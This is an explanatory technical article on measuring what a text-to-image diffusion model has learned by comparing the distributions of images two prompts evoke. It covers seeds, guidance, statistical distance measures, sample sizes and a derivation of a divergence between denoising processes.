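# Comparing the images that prompts evoke to find out what a text-to-image model has learned

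## How a prompt becomes a distribution of images

A text-to-image model produces images from a written prompt. For the prompt "snow leopard" it produces a spotted cat, and for "Bengal tiger" a striped one. The two animals differ in many other ways, such as range, weight and prey. Researchers can't look up which of these differences the model has learned, but they can compare the images it produces.

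Liu and Soatto (2024), in *Conjuring Semantic Similarity*, compared the prompts "snow leopard" and "Bengal tiger". They took the noisy, half-finished images that Stable Diffusion, an openly released model, produces while generating a snow leopard, and had the model clean up the same images under each prompt. Under "Bengal tiger", the spots on the coat became stripes, and stripes also appeared on the face. When they started from half-finished tigers, the reverse happened. At least in this example, the images of the two animals differed mostly in their fur.

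The same prompt can produce many different images, some more likely than others. This is easy to miss in ordinary use. A careful comparison of prompts compares the whole range of images each one can produce.

### From prompt to finished image

Stable Diffusion and most of its successors are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design that Stable Diffusion follows.

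A network called the text encoder first turns the prompt into vectors, known as the text embedding. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It returns 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, with padding if the prompt is short. The program then generates random noise on a compressed grid, which takes less computation to work on than pixels. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a grid of 64 by 64.

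The denoiser then takes the noisy grid, the current noise level and the text embedding, and estimates which part of the grid is noise. The sampler removes some of the estimated noise and passes the result back to the denoiser for another round. The text influences the estimate through cross-attention, in which each position in the grid takes more information from the prompt vectors that match it more closely. After the last round, a decoder turns the grid into pixels in a single pass.

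This works because of how the denoiser is trained. Developers take a captioned image, add a known amount of noise, and adjust the denoiser to reduce the squared error between its estimate of the noise and the noise they added. A denoiser that does this well has also learned the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable given the caption. Sampling follows that direction from pure noise to an image.

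Newer models keep this design but change the components. According to the survey *Generative Models* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3 combines CLIP with T5-XXL, a text-only language model. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter text encoder that feeds a 5-billion-parameter denoiser. *Lens* (2026) adds a "Reasoner", which rewrites a vague request as a detailed prompt before generation starts. When someone compares two short phrases on such a system, the images come from two long descriptions, so part of any difference between the images may come from the rewriting.

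### Seeds

The seed is a number that fixes the random starting noise, so the same prompt, seed and settings produce the same image. Changing only the seed produces a different image, though the differences are less haphazard than one might expect.

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports the largest study of this: 1,024 seeds, 22,512 prompts and two models, which makes about 46 million images. A classifier trained to guess the seed from the image alone was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, where blind guessing would succeed once in 1,024 tries. Some seeds tended to give greyscale pictures whatever the prompt, others a band of white sky or a border round the frame. The researchers also changed seeds partway through a generation and saw no visible effect, from which they concluded that the starting noise does nearly all the work. (They used DDIM, a sampler that people often run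 with no added noise after the start, so other samplers may behave differently.)

The most useful result for comparing prompts is that an object's position, size and depth depended largely on the seed and hardly on modifiers such as "red" or "wooden". The study tested 40 kinds of object with 22 modifiers, in prompts such as "a red truck". If two prompts share a seed, then, their images will have much of their composition in common, and the remaining differences are easier to attribute to the wording. A seed can also add features of its own, such as a border. This is harmless when it happens under both prompts, but a seed that happens to suit one prompt can make the comparison misleading, so it is better to use many seeds.

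### Guidance

Guidance is a sampling setting that strengthens the prompt's influence on the image, usually at the cost of variety. The standard form comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they sometimes deleted the condition (a class label in their experiments, a prompt in a text-to-image model), so that one network learned to denoise both with it and without it. At each sampling step they then combined the two estimates:

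guided estimate = (1 + w) × estimate with the prompt − w × estimate without it

When the guidance weight w is zero, there is no guidance. Raising w pushes the image further in the direction the prompt was already moving it. In theory, this favours images whose prompt is easy to recognise, because the target distribution is the model's distribution for the prompt multiplied by the w-th power of the probability of the prompt given the image. Real samplers do not quite produce this distribution, and researchers have been working out which one they produce instead.

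Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solved a simplified case exactly. They treated the images for a prompt as several clusters and the images without a prompt as one broad cloud. In this case, guidance exaggerates whatever sets each cluster apart from the cloud and draws samples towards a central image, the one the sampler would reach from no noise. They tested for this pull towards the central image on FLUX-Klein-9B, a current model, using prompts whose images divided almost evenly between two options, such as a subject facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. As guidance rose, the option shown in the central image appeared in a growing share of samples, but not in all of them, as their theory predicts.

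Guidance complicates any comparison between prompts. Suppose two prompts both give red flowers in half their images and white ones in the other half. If the central image happens to be red for one prompt and white for the other, strong guidance will make the two sets of images differ, although the model treats the prompts alike without guidance. Liu and Soatto used a guidance scale of 7.5, well above the unguided setting, so their distances describe the model as people commonly run it.

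### The evoked distribution

When the model, the number of steps, the guidance and every other setting are fixed, the generated image x depends only on the random noise z and the prompt y, so x = g(z, y) for some function g. Since z is random, x is random too, and for a given prompt the distribution of z determines the distribution of x. The evoked distribution, written p(x|y), describes all the images the model could produce for prompt y under those settings, with their probabilities.

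In this approach, two prompts mean the same thing to a model to the extent that they evoke the same distribution of images. The project page for *Conjuring Semantic Similarity* (2026) gives the example of "A man with a jersey is dunking the ball" and "The ball is being dunked by a man", which differ in grammar and in whether they mention a jersey. The distance between p(x|y₁) and p(x|y₂) measures how much these differences affect the images the model generates. Liu and Soatto measure this distance along the denoising process. According to the same page, meaning in this sense belongs to the whole generative process, not just the trained network, so the same weights can assign a prompt a different meaning if the sampler changes.

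Researchers cannot write out p(x|y), the distribution of images x given a prompt y, in full, so they sample images from it. Two prompts can produce the same kinds of images in different proportions. For example, both may produce horses facing left and horses facing right, but one mostly left and the other mostly right. A single image from each prompt would not reveal this difference. Researchers judge any such difference against within-prompt variation, which is how much images of the same prompt differ from one another.

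In some current models that variation is small. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, drew four images per prompt from SDXL-Turbo and from Flux.1 [schnell] and scored each set with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct images in the set. Both models averaged about 2 out of a possible 4. When the researchers searched for starting noises that would make the images differ, SDXL-Turbo reached 4 and Flux about 2.8, so both models could produce more variety than they did from ordinary noise. An evoked distribution shows what a model tends to produce, so an image that appears once in a hundred thousand seeds has almost no effect on it, even though the model can make that image.

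Both of those models had gone through distillation, further training that lets them generate an image in a few steps. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) links the loss of variety to this kind of acceleration. A narrow distribution makes small differences between prompts easier to see, but a variant's absence may be a side effect of distillation rather than evidence about the model's concept.

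### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a word's meaning lies in how people use it goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In 1954, the linguist Zellig Harris gave it a statistical form, now known as the distributional hypothesis, the hypothesis that we can learn about an expression's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. In the 2010s, researchers applied this by counting contexts in large collections of text to build word vectors.

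*Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (Liu, Trager and colleagues, 2023) represents a prompt by the distribution of texts with which a language model might continue it. If two prompts give every possible continuation the same score, then by this definition they mean the same thing to the model. To measure the distance between two prompts, the researchers sampled continuations from both, scored each continuation under both, and averaged the gap between the logarithms of the scores. Ten to twenty continuations per prompt were enough, but comparing only the next word was not, because a word like "The" is often the most likely next word whatever the prompt is about. Liu and Soatto applied the same definition to images, using pictures instead of continuations.

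Bender and Koller (2020) make a well-known objection to the text-only version in *Climbing towards NLU*. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate one of two people writing to each other. It can keep up small talk, but it fails when asked to help build a weapon from sticks, because it has never connected words to things. They also reject the appeal to Wittgenstein, because they take "use" to mean use among people in the world, not distribution in a text corpus.

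The objection applies only in part to text-to-image models. In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller give a language model a large stock of photographs with nothing to connect them to the text, and conclude that it still could not say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Captioned images supply that connection, and they accept that such data could teach some aspects of meaning, to the extent that it reflects the speaker's intent. Captioned photographs show a good deal about what "tiger" means and much less about what "promise" means. Liu and Soatto concede this limitation for expressions such as "imaginary numbers" and "conscience". An evoked distribution is best taken as the visible part of a meaning, which is a large part for words that name animals and furniture.

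### Changing one phrase at a time

People were making such comparisons before anyone had stated the definition. *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2021) crossed 12 subjects with 12 styles and 9 seeds, for 1,296 images from an older generator called VQGAN+CLIP, mainly to learn whether users should try several seeds. *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models* (Witteveen and Andrews, 2022) is a closer forerunner. Witteveen and Andrews held the seed and sampler fixed in Stable Diffusion, added one word or phrase to a constant base prompt, and measured how much the image changed. They did this for over 2,000 prompt variations and more than 15,000 images.

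They used two measures of image similarity, LPIPS and one based on the VGG network, both of which compare the features that a vision network detects in two pictures. They also compared the CLIP text embeddings of the two prompts. Higher numbers mean that less changed:

| Added to the base prompt | Images (LPIPS) | Images (VGG) | Text embeddings (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive words | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.839 |
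| Nouns | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.200 |
| Artists' names | 0.465 | 0.530 | 0.627 |

Descriptive words changed the image least by every measure, while nouns added new content and changed it a great deal. Witteveen and Andrews call artists' names the most extreme case, because adding "in the style of" a painter often altered the medium, the colours and even the apparent race of the person shown. Artists' names changed the image more than nouns did when measured with LPIPS, but not with VGG. The two kinds of addition had effects of similar size on both image measures, although nouns moved the text embedding much further from the base prompt than artists' names did.

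Some lighting terms, such as "ambient lighting", could change the content of the scene, while others, such as "beautiful volumetric lighting", did little. Often, repeating a word had no effect, though five repetitions of "minimalist" emptied the background and began to alter the subject.

This is incomplete as a study of evoked distributions because it compares pairs of images at the same seed and doesn't report how much images vary within a prompt. A similarity of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret, because two seeds of the unchanged prompt might differ by as much. The procedure of fixing the noise and changing the words is still used, though.

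### Three places to look for a concept

If a model has learned the difference between a snow leopard and a Bengal tiger, there should be traces of it in the text embedding, in the denoiser's internal activations, and in the images produced at the end. The text embedding is available before any noise enters and is always the same for a given prompt. The activations, which are the values inside the denoiser as it runs, change with the seed and from step to step.

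In a standard design, the denoiser receives the prompt only as a text embedding, so two prompts can evoke different distributions of images only if their embeddings differ. But different embeddings don't always produce different images. Repeating an adjective changes the embedding, yet Witteveen and Andrews saw that it often leaves the image unchanged. Comparing images therefore shows which of the distinctions in the embeddings the denoiser acts on.

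When two prompts evoke the same images, comparing the images doesn't show where the model lost the distinction between the prompts. The text encoder may not have encoded it, or the denoiser may not have used the encoded difference. Finding out which happened requires tracing the distinction through the embedding and the activations. This takes access to the model's internals, while anyone who can enter prompts can compare images.

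## Comparing sets of finished images

The simplest way to compare two prompts uses only finished images. A researcher fixes the model and its settings, generates n images for each prompt, and passes them all through a separate vision model. That model turns each image into a vector, called an image embedding, and similar images usually get similar vectors. The researcher then computes a distance between the two sets of vectors and checks whether it is larger than the distance expected between two sets generated from the same prompt.

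CLIP is a common choice for the embedding. Its image encoder turns each picture into one vector, and early versions of Stable Diffusion use its text encoder to process prompts.

### Measuring the distance

Call the embeddings of the first prompt's images a₁, …, aₙ and those of the second prompt's images b₁, …, bₙ, all scaled to length 1. The centroid of a set is the average of its vectors, written ā or b̄. The centroid cosine distance depends on the angle between the two centroids:

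d = 1 − (ā · b̄) / (‖ā‖ ‖b̄‖)

The distance is zero when the centroids point the same way. Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), in *Diversity and Diffusion*, used it to compare Stable Diffusion's images of 1,000 kinds of object with photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Some distances were large because the prompt was ambiguous. For "drake", ImageNet contains ducks, while Stable Diffusion produced pictures of the musician. The researchers had to reword 105 of the 1,000 prompts for this reason.

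A centroid is only an average, so two different sets of images can have the same one. Suppose one prompt produces red roses and white tulips in equal numbers, and another produces red tulips and white roses, also in equal numbers. If the embedding adds a part for colour to a part for the flower, the two centroids are identical, even though no kind of picture appears in both sets.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can pick up such differences. It relies on a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two vectors. The usual one is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

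k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth σ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. Many researchers set it to the median distance between all pairs of images. The squared MMD is then

MMD² = average k(aᵢ, aⱼ) + average k(bᵢ, bⱼ) − 2 × average k(aᵢ, bⱼ)

where the first two averages leave out the comparison of an image with itself. If images resemble others of their own prompt more than they resemble those of the other prompt, MMD² is positive. With unlimited images, it would be zero only if the two distributions of embeddings were the same. For the roses and tulips it is positive, because a red rose has exact matches in its own set and only half-matches in the other.

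This depends on the kernel. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, used cosine similarity instead of the RBF kernel. This reduces MMD² to the squared distance between the two average vectors, which is zero for the roses and tulips. They wanted to find typing errors that change the images as much as possible, and MMD was one of several measures they tried. To decide which words to misspell, they ranked the words of a prompt by how much the images changed when each word was deleted.

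Leave-one-out nearest-centroid classification gives a percentage, which is easier to interpret. The researcher holds out one image, say aᵢ, and computes the centroid of the other n − 1 images of its prompt and the centroid of all n images of the other prompt. The held-out image counts as correct if it is closer to its own centroid:

‖aᵢ − ā₋ᵢ‖² < ‖aᵢ − b̄‖²

Here ā₋ᵢ is the average without image i. After doing this for all 2n images, the researcher reports the share that came out correct. An accuracy of 100 per cent means that the two sets separate completely, and about 50 per cent is what guessing would give. (Marwood and colleagues could set aside separate test images, since they had generated 1,250 for each kind of object. Leaving one out is a way to manage with few.)

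ACVA-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that differ only slightly, uses these measures. They give only the size of the difference between two sets of images. To find out what the difference is, researchers use other methods, such as having a model describe it in a caption.

### The within-prompt baseline

An example with invented numbers shows how the baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose an image embedding is a single number measuring the warmth of the colours, and someone generates four images for "a cosy kitchen" and four for "a snug kitchen". The table shows two possible outcomes.

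| Invented example | Cosy | Snug | Gap between averages | Average difference, same prompt | Average difference, different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 2, 5, 7, 10 | 4, 8, 9, 11 | 2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Outcome 2 | 5.7, 5.9, 6.1, 6.3 | 7.7, 7.9, 8.1, 8.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

In both outcomes the snug kitchens are warmer by 2 on average, so the averages alone cannot distinguish the two outcomes. In the first, two images of the same prompt differ by 4.0 on average and two images of different prompts by only 3.6, so the gap of 2 between the averages is no evidence that the prompts differ. In the second, images of different prompts are about six times as far apart as images of the same prompt.

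A permutation test turns this comparison into a probability. It assumes that both prompts evoke the same distribution, so the labels "cosy" and "snug" are arbitrary and all 70 ways of dividing the eight images into two labelled groups of four were equally likely. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one by chance. In the first outcome, 32 of the 70 divisions give a gap of 2 or more, so the p-value is 32/70, or 0.46. In the second outcome, only the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped give a gap that large, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.03.

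Larger sets can be divided in too many ways to try them all, so a program shuffles the images at random. The published code for *Charting the Parrot's Song* (2025) pools the two sets, shuffles the images, splits them into two sets of the original sizes and recomputes MMD. It repeats this many times and reports the share of shuffles whose MMD is at least as large as that of the original sets. The same procedure works for centroid distance or classification accuracy.

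Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, chose a different test over MMD because MMD only measures distance and has no threshold for deciding when two distributions differ. A permutation test supplies that threshold, and Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, combine it with MMD. Their test found a clear difference between AI-generated art and human art, although people in an earlier study could tell the two apart only about 58 per cent of the time.

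That result also shows why a p-value is not enough. With enough images, a test can detect a difference that few people would notice and that has little to do with the concept in the prompt. A comparison of prompts should also report how large the difference is relative to the variation among images from the same prompt.

### How many images are enough

Three images per prompt are too few for any of these measures, though people often judge a prompt from three or four. Six images can be split into a first and second group of three in only 20 ways, and swapping the two groups doesn't change the distance between them. The p-value from a permutation test therefore can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1, however different the images are.

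Centroid distance has the opposite problem, because with few images it is large even when both prompts evoke the same distribution. If images lie an average squared distance of 1 from the true centre of that distribution, the centroid of m images lies an average squared distance of 1/m from it. The average squared distance between the two prompts' centroids is then 2/m, which is about 0.67 with three images per prompt and 0.1 with 20.

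Leave-one-out classification has the opposite bias, giving accuracy below one half when the two prompts' images don't differ. In that case, the expected squared distance from a new image to the centroid of m images is 1 + 1/m units. With three images per prompt, the held-out image is compared with the centroid of the two remaining images from its own set, at an expected squared distance of 1.5 units, and the centroid of the three images from the other set, at 1.33 units. The other prompt's centroid is closer on average because it is calculated from more images, so the held-out image is assigned to the wrong prompt more than half the time.

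The effect can be large. If the embeddings follow a normal distribution and vary equally in 100 directions, accuracy would be about 20 per cent with three images per prompt and about 48 per cent with 20 images. An accuracy of 50 per cent from three images each would then hint at a real difference, though most readers would take it to mean there was none. One remedy is to drop an image from the other set as well, so that both centroids are averages of n − 1 images. Another is to run a permutation test on the accuracy, since the shuffled sets have the same bias.

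How many images to generate depends on what one wants to estimate. *Semantic Approach to Quantifying the Consistency of Diffusion Model Image Generation* (Bent, 2024) directly measures how much a model's images of the same prompt vary. Its semantic consistency score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of every pair of images of one prompt, multiplied by 100, with negative similarities counted as zero. Over 100 prompts, the model SDXL averaged 88.9 and PixArt-α, another open model, averaged 93.4, so PixArt-α's images of a prompt varied less. Thirteen people compared the two models' images side by side and picked the more consistent set. The set they picked most often was also the one with the higher score for 94 per cent of prompts.

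To choose the number of repetitions, Bent computed the score for ten prompts with between 10 and 100 seeds. Twenty seeds were enough to come within 1 per cent of the score from 100 seeds. This is a useful minimum for estimating the baseline, but 20 images may be too few to detect a small difference between two prompts. One per cent of a score near 90 is almost a point, and two similar prompts may differ by less than that.

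*ProTIP* sets the number of images during the experiment. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how often a small typing error changes the images a model produces. They used captions from a standard collection of photographs as prompts, altered characters in 10 or 20 per cent of the words, and generated images from the original and altered versions. They used CLIP to score each image's similarity to the original prompt, then ran a two-sample t-test to check whether the altered prompt's images scored lower.

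The test is sequential, with up to five looks at the data. It stops at any look where the difference is already clear or a clear difference has become unlikely. Looking repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, so each look has a stricter threshold, between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, to keep the overall chance at 5 per cent. The first look comes after about 12 images per prompt and the last after about 59. A single test with the same power would need about 38. The sequential test can therefore need more images, but when nothing differs it stops after about 22 or 23 per prompt on average. Zhang and colleagues tested 400 misspelled versions of one caption on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They found no significant change for 347 of them, and 246 of those tests stopped at the first look.

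These savings come with a high rate of missed differences. The design misses a shift of half a standard deviation in the CLIP score 30 per cent of the time, and it misses smaller shifts more often. The number of images needed grows with the inverse square of the shift, so a single test for a quarter of a standard deviation would take about 150 images per prompt. The test also checks only for a worse match to the original wording, so two prompts whose images match it equally well will pass as the same even if the images differ in other ways.

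More recent studies differ on how many images to use per prompt. *Safer Prompts* (2025) used 75, as a compromise between an earlier study that used 500 and another that found 20 to 30 enough to represent the variety. Mukherjee and Chang report that 5 to 10 images per group often suffice for their MMD test, but they compared groups such as different handwritten digits, or human and machine art, which differ much more than images from two phrasings of one request. For similar prompts, 20 images each is reasonable for a rough baseline, but a finding of "no difference" requires many more.

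### What the image embedding leaves out

Every measure so far depends on the vision model that produced the vectors. If that model gives two kinds of picture the same vector, the distance between them is zero, however different they look to a person.

Researchers who evaluate image generators have met this problem for years. Their standard measure has been the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones using Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories. It summarises each set by its average vector μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers in the vectors vary together:

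FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. *TRIG* (2026) reviews two successors to FID. KID keeps the Inception vectors but replaces the Fréchet distance with a kernel distance, and CMMD combines CLIP vectors with MMD. *TRIG* also cites evidence that the bias in FID estimates varies between generators, so even a ranking of two generators can be wrong.

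FID is poorly suited to comparing two prompts, because 20 images are far too few to estimate how the 2,048 numbers in an Inception vector vary together. The covariance part of the distance, which depends on that estimate, may not add much anyway. When Marwood and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance on CLIP vectors, the part that compares centroids correlated strongly with the performance of a classifier trained on the images, but the covariance part did not.

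Even for its original purpose, FID has become less trustworthy as generators have improved. *FeaTok* (2026) reports that real photographs held back from ImageNet's training set score 1.68 against that set. Some generators now score below 1.68, although their images are still easy to tell from photographs. Training a generator directly on Inception's vectors can lower its FID from 3.31 to 0.81, while training on newer vision models improves the structure of objects but worsens FID. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) describes early experiments in which generators produced poor images despite an FID between 0.9 and 2.1.

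The proposed replacement, FDr⁶, averages Fréchet distances over six vision models. It divides each distance by the one between ImageNet's training and validation images, so a value of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training images as the real photographs in the validation set are. *Representation Fréchet Loss* still treats the choice of vision model as an open problem, because a generator might learn to exploit six models just as it might exploit one.

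Comparisons of prompts are safer in one respect, since nobody has trained the generator to score well on them, but they have the same blind spots. *TRIG* observes that none of the usual measures uses a vision model built to capture texture, which would matter for a pair such as "silk" and "satin". Using CLIP to judge a generator that CLIP steers is also risky, because a distinction that CLIP represents poorly may be missing from both the images and the measurement. To reduce the risk of overfitting to one model, Gao and colleagues searched for harmful misspellings with one version of CLIP and scored the results with another.

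Using two or three unrelated vision models is a better check. It is best to report each distance separately, because an average could hide a difference that only one model detects. Even if every distance is near zero, the conclusion should be limited to the features those models capture.

### Seeds and guidance

The two prompts can use the same seeds or different ones. Either choice gives a fair sample of each evoked distribution, but the two choices require different tests.

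Shared seeds produce pairs of images with similar compositions, so the permutation test should swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs. Shuffling all the images together would break up the pairs and make the shuffled sets differ more than they should, which could hide real differences. Swapping needs at least six pairs to get a p-value below 0.05, since five pairs allow only 32 labellings, which give at most 16 distinct differences between the sets. In leave-one-out classification, the researcher should hold out both images of a pair. Otherwise the other image in the pair stays in its prompt's centroid and moves that centroid closer to the held-out image.

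When two prompts are run with the same seeds, a large difference within pairs of images does not show that the prompts produce different distributions. Suppose seed 7 gives a horse facing left under the first prompt and right under the second, and seed 8 does the reverse. Every pair differs, but the two sets contain the same pictures. The average difference within pairs, which Witteveen and Andrews measured, would be large here, even though the distance between the distributions is zero.

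In *Determinism of Randomness*, Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) examined why some seeds produce images that follow the prompt much less closely than others. In their account, most small changes to the starting noise barely affect the image's content, but changes in a few directions affect it strongly. An unlucky seed can therefore produce an image unlike most others made from the same prompt.

Both prompts need the same guidance level, which also affects the baseline, the variation among images from a single prompt. Marwood and colleagues found that the spread of images around their centroid was 40 per cent smaller at the default guidance of 7.5 than at 2.5 (on Stable Diffusion's scale, where 1 means no guidance). The same gap between centroids would therefore look larger relative to that variation at 7.5.

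The lower guidance setting also seems to represent the objects better. A classifier trained only on images made at 2.5 recognised 43.4 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs, against 26.3 per cent for one trained on images made at 7.5. With guidance switched off, most images became incoherent. It makes sense to repeat a comparison at two or more settings, and to be wary of a difference that appears only under strong guidance.

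### Prompt rewriting

Many commercial services have a language model rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it, as Lens does with its Reasoner. Bent left DALL-E 3 out of her study partly for this reason and partly because users could not set its seed.

According to OpenAI's documentation for its image generation tool, a conversational model still revises the prompt automatically, and the service returns the revised text. In its example, the request is for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". The revised prompt specifies that the otter is wearing the scarf and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. A researcher studying how the image model handles the ambiguous phrase would instead see how the language model had interpreted it. The tool's listed options include size, quality and background, but no seed. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide also describes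 how developers can call the image model without a conversational model in between.

Google's Imagen complicates the comparison further because several versions rewrite prompts by default, and each image can get its own rewritten prompt, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*. In the page's example, a request for two paintings of a raccoon in formal clothes produces one prompt that describes a tuxedo and another that describes a suit with a black jacket, and their backgrounds and lighting differ too. The variation among such images comes partly from the rewriting, so the within-prompt baseline no longer measures the image model alone. Users can turn rewriting off, though Google warns that the images may then be worse or fit the prompt less well. If they leave it on, they see the new wording only when the original prompt has fewer than 30 words.

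If a service's prompt rewriting can't be turned off, researchers can save the rewritten prompts and check whether those prompts already differ in the same way as the images. Any distance they measure between the sets of images then reflects the whole service, including the rewriting, and not just the image model.

Versions of the same model family can also differ in whether they rewrite prompts by default. Black Forest Labs' *Generate or edit an image with FLUX.2 [FLEX] (recommended for editing)* lists rewriting, under the name "prompt upsampling", as on by default in the company's paid service. Users of that service can set the seed and the guidance. For the downloadable FLUX.2 [dev], Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* describes the same step as optional, running only if the user sets a value for it. Someone who enters the same phrase in both with default settings may be giving the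 two models quite different prompts.

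## Comparing the denoising process under two prompts

Any distance between sets of finished images depends on the vision model that turned the images into vectors. A researcher can avoid using a vision model by giving the denoiser the same noisy image under two prompts and measuring how much its estimates of the noise differ, since those estimates depend on the prompt.

Liu and Soatto based their distance between sentences on an exact formula for the divergence between two denoising processes, which they simplified enough to run on a single graphics card. The simplified distance ranks pairs of sentences by similarity roughly as people do, but it no longer exactly equals the divergence.

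### Adding noise and removing it

In continuous time, a diffusion model follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE), an equation for something that moves partly in a predictable way and partly at random. For adding noise to an image, the equation is

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

Here x is the image as a list of numbers, and the time t runs from 0 for a clean image to T for almost pure noise. Over each short interval dt, the drift f(x, t) changes the image predictably, usually by shrinking all its numbers towards zero. The term g(t) dw adds fresh random noise, and g(t) sets its strength. The prompt does not appear in this equation because every image receives noise in the same way.

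Generation runs the process backwards, with t falling from T to 0. Its equation is the reverse-time SDE:

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² s(x, t | y)] dt + g(t) dw̄

The term s(x, t | y) is the score, the direction in which the noisy image x becomes more probable given the prompt y. The bar on dw̄ marks noise added while time runs backwards. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) explain in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* that with the exact score and the right starting distribution, this equation reverses the noising process, so the noisy images at each time t have the same distribution in both directions.

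In practice the denoiser supplies an approximate score. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which Liu and Soatto used, outputs an estimate ε of the noise, and the score is −ε/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise at that step. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes predicting the noise and estimating the score as equivalent up to a scaling factor. This factor changes from step to step, so it affects the sum of the differences.

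The reverse-time equations for two prompts differ only in the score. Both runs start from the same distribution of random noise, so any difference in the images they tend to produce must come from the difference between s(x, t | y₁) and s(x, t | y₂).

### Deriving the divergence

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the average of log(P/Q) over samples drawn from P. Suppose one prompt gives horses facing left half the time, and another gives them 90 per cent of the time. The divergence from the first to the second is

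0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

In the other direction it is about 0.37. The two values differ because each averages over a different set of samples.

Liu and Soatto apply KL divergence to whole runs of the denoiser. Each run traces a path from pure noise to a finished image. Prompt y₁ defines a probability distribution P₁ over such paths, and prompt y₂ defines P₂. Nobody can write these distributions out, but cutting the run into short steps of length Δt makes it possible to calculate the divergence between them.

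1. From a noisy image x, one step leads to a normally distributed cloud of possible next images. Both prompts give the cloud the same variance, g²Δt, but they place its centre differently. The centres are g²Δt ‖s₁ − s₂‖ apart, where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores at x.

2. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance. For this step that is (g²Δt)² ‖s₁ − s₂‖² / (2g²Δt), or ½ g² ‖s₁ − s₂‖² Δt.

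3. The divergence for a whole run is the sum of the average divergences of its steps. The starting noise contributes nothing, since it has the same distribution under both prompts.

4. As the steps get shorter, the sum becomes an integral:

KL(P₂ ‖ P₁) = ½ E₂ ∫₀ᵀ g(t)² ‖s(x, t | y₁) − s(x, t | y₂)‖² dt

E₂ means an average over runs under prompt y₂. To get KL(P₁ ‖ P₂), one averages over runs under y₁ instead.

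Girsanov's theorem makes the last step rigorous. For two SDEs with the same noise but different drifts, it gives the ratio of the probabilities they assign to a path. The logarithm of that ratio has two parts. The first is the sum over time of the gap between the scores, scaled by g, times the random noise at each moment. The second is half the integral of the square of this scaled gap. Averaging over runs under y₂ leaves only the second part, because the noise at each moment averages zero whatever happened before.

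The theorem assumes Novikov's condition, which keeps the gap from becoming so large that the averages are no longer valid. *From Score Approximation to Distribution Approximation in Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Truong, 2026) gives the same derivation with an extra term for runs that start from different distributions.

Liu and Soatto want a distance that does not depend on the order of the prompts, so they add the two directions together. The result is the Jeffreys divergence:

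J(y₁, y₂) = KL(P₁ ‖ P₂) + KL(P₂ ‖ P₁) = T × average of g(t)² ‖s(x, t | y₁) − s(x, t | y₂)‖²

The average takes t uniformly between 0 and T, and takes x equally often from runs under each prompt.

In an earlier abstract, Liu and Soatto called the measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the formula computes the Jeffreys divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. It is always close to that limit for prompts whose images hardly overlap. The Jeffreys divergence keeps growing as the overlap shrinks, and becomes infinite when there is none.

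### Algorithm 1

The paper's Algorithm 1 estimates this average by random sampling, known as the Monte Carlo method. For prompts y₁ and y₂, one Monte Carlo step goes as follows:

1. Draw random noise.
2. Denoise it under y₁, keeping all the half-finished images.
3. Denoise the same noise under y₂, again keeping the half-finished images.
4. Give each half-finished image from the y₁ run to the denoiser under both prompts, and compute the squared difference between its two predictions.
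5. Do the same for the images from the y₂ run.
6. Average the squared differences within each run and add the two averages.

The program repeats this k times with new noise and averages the results.

The algorithm gives the denoiser a single half-finished image of a leopard and measures how much its prediction changes when the prompt changes. It never subtracts an image in one run from an image in the other. Although the two runs start from the same noise, the leopard and the tiger may be in different poses by the middle of a run, and subtracting them would mostly measure the poses.

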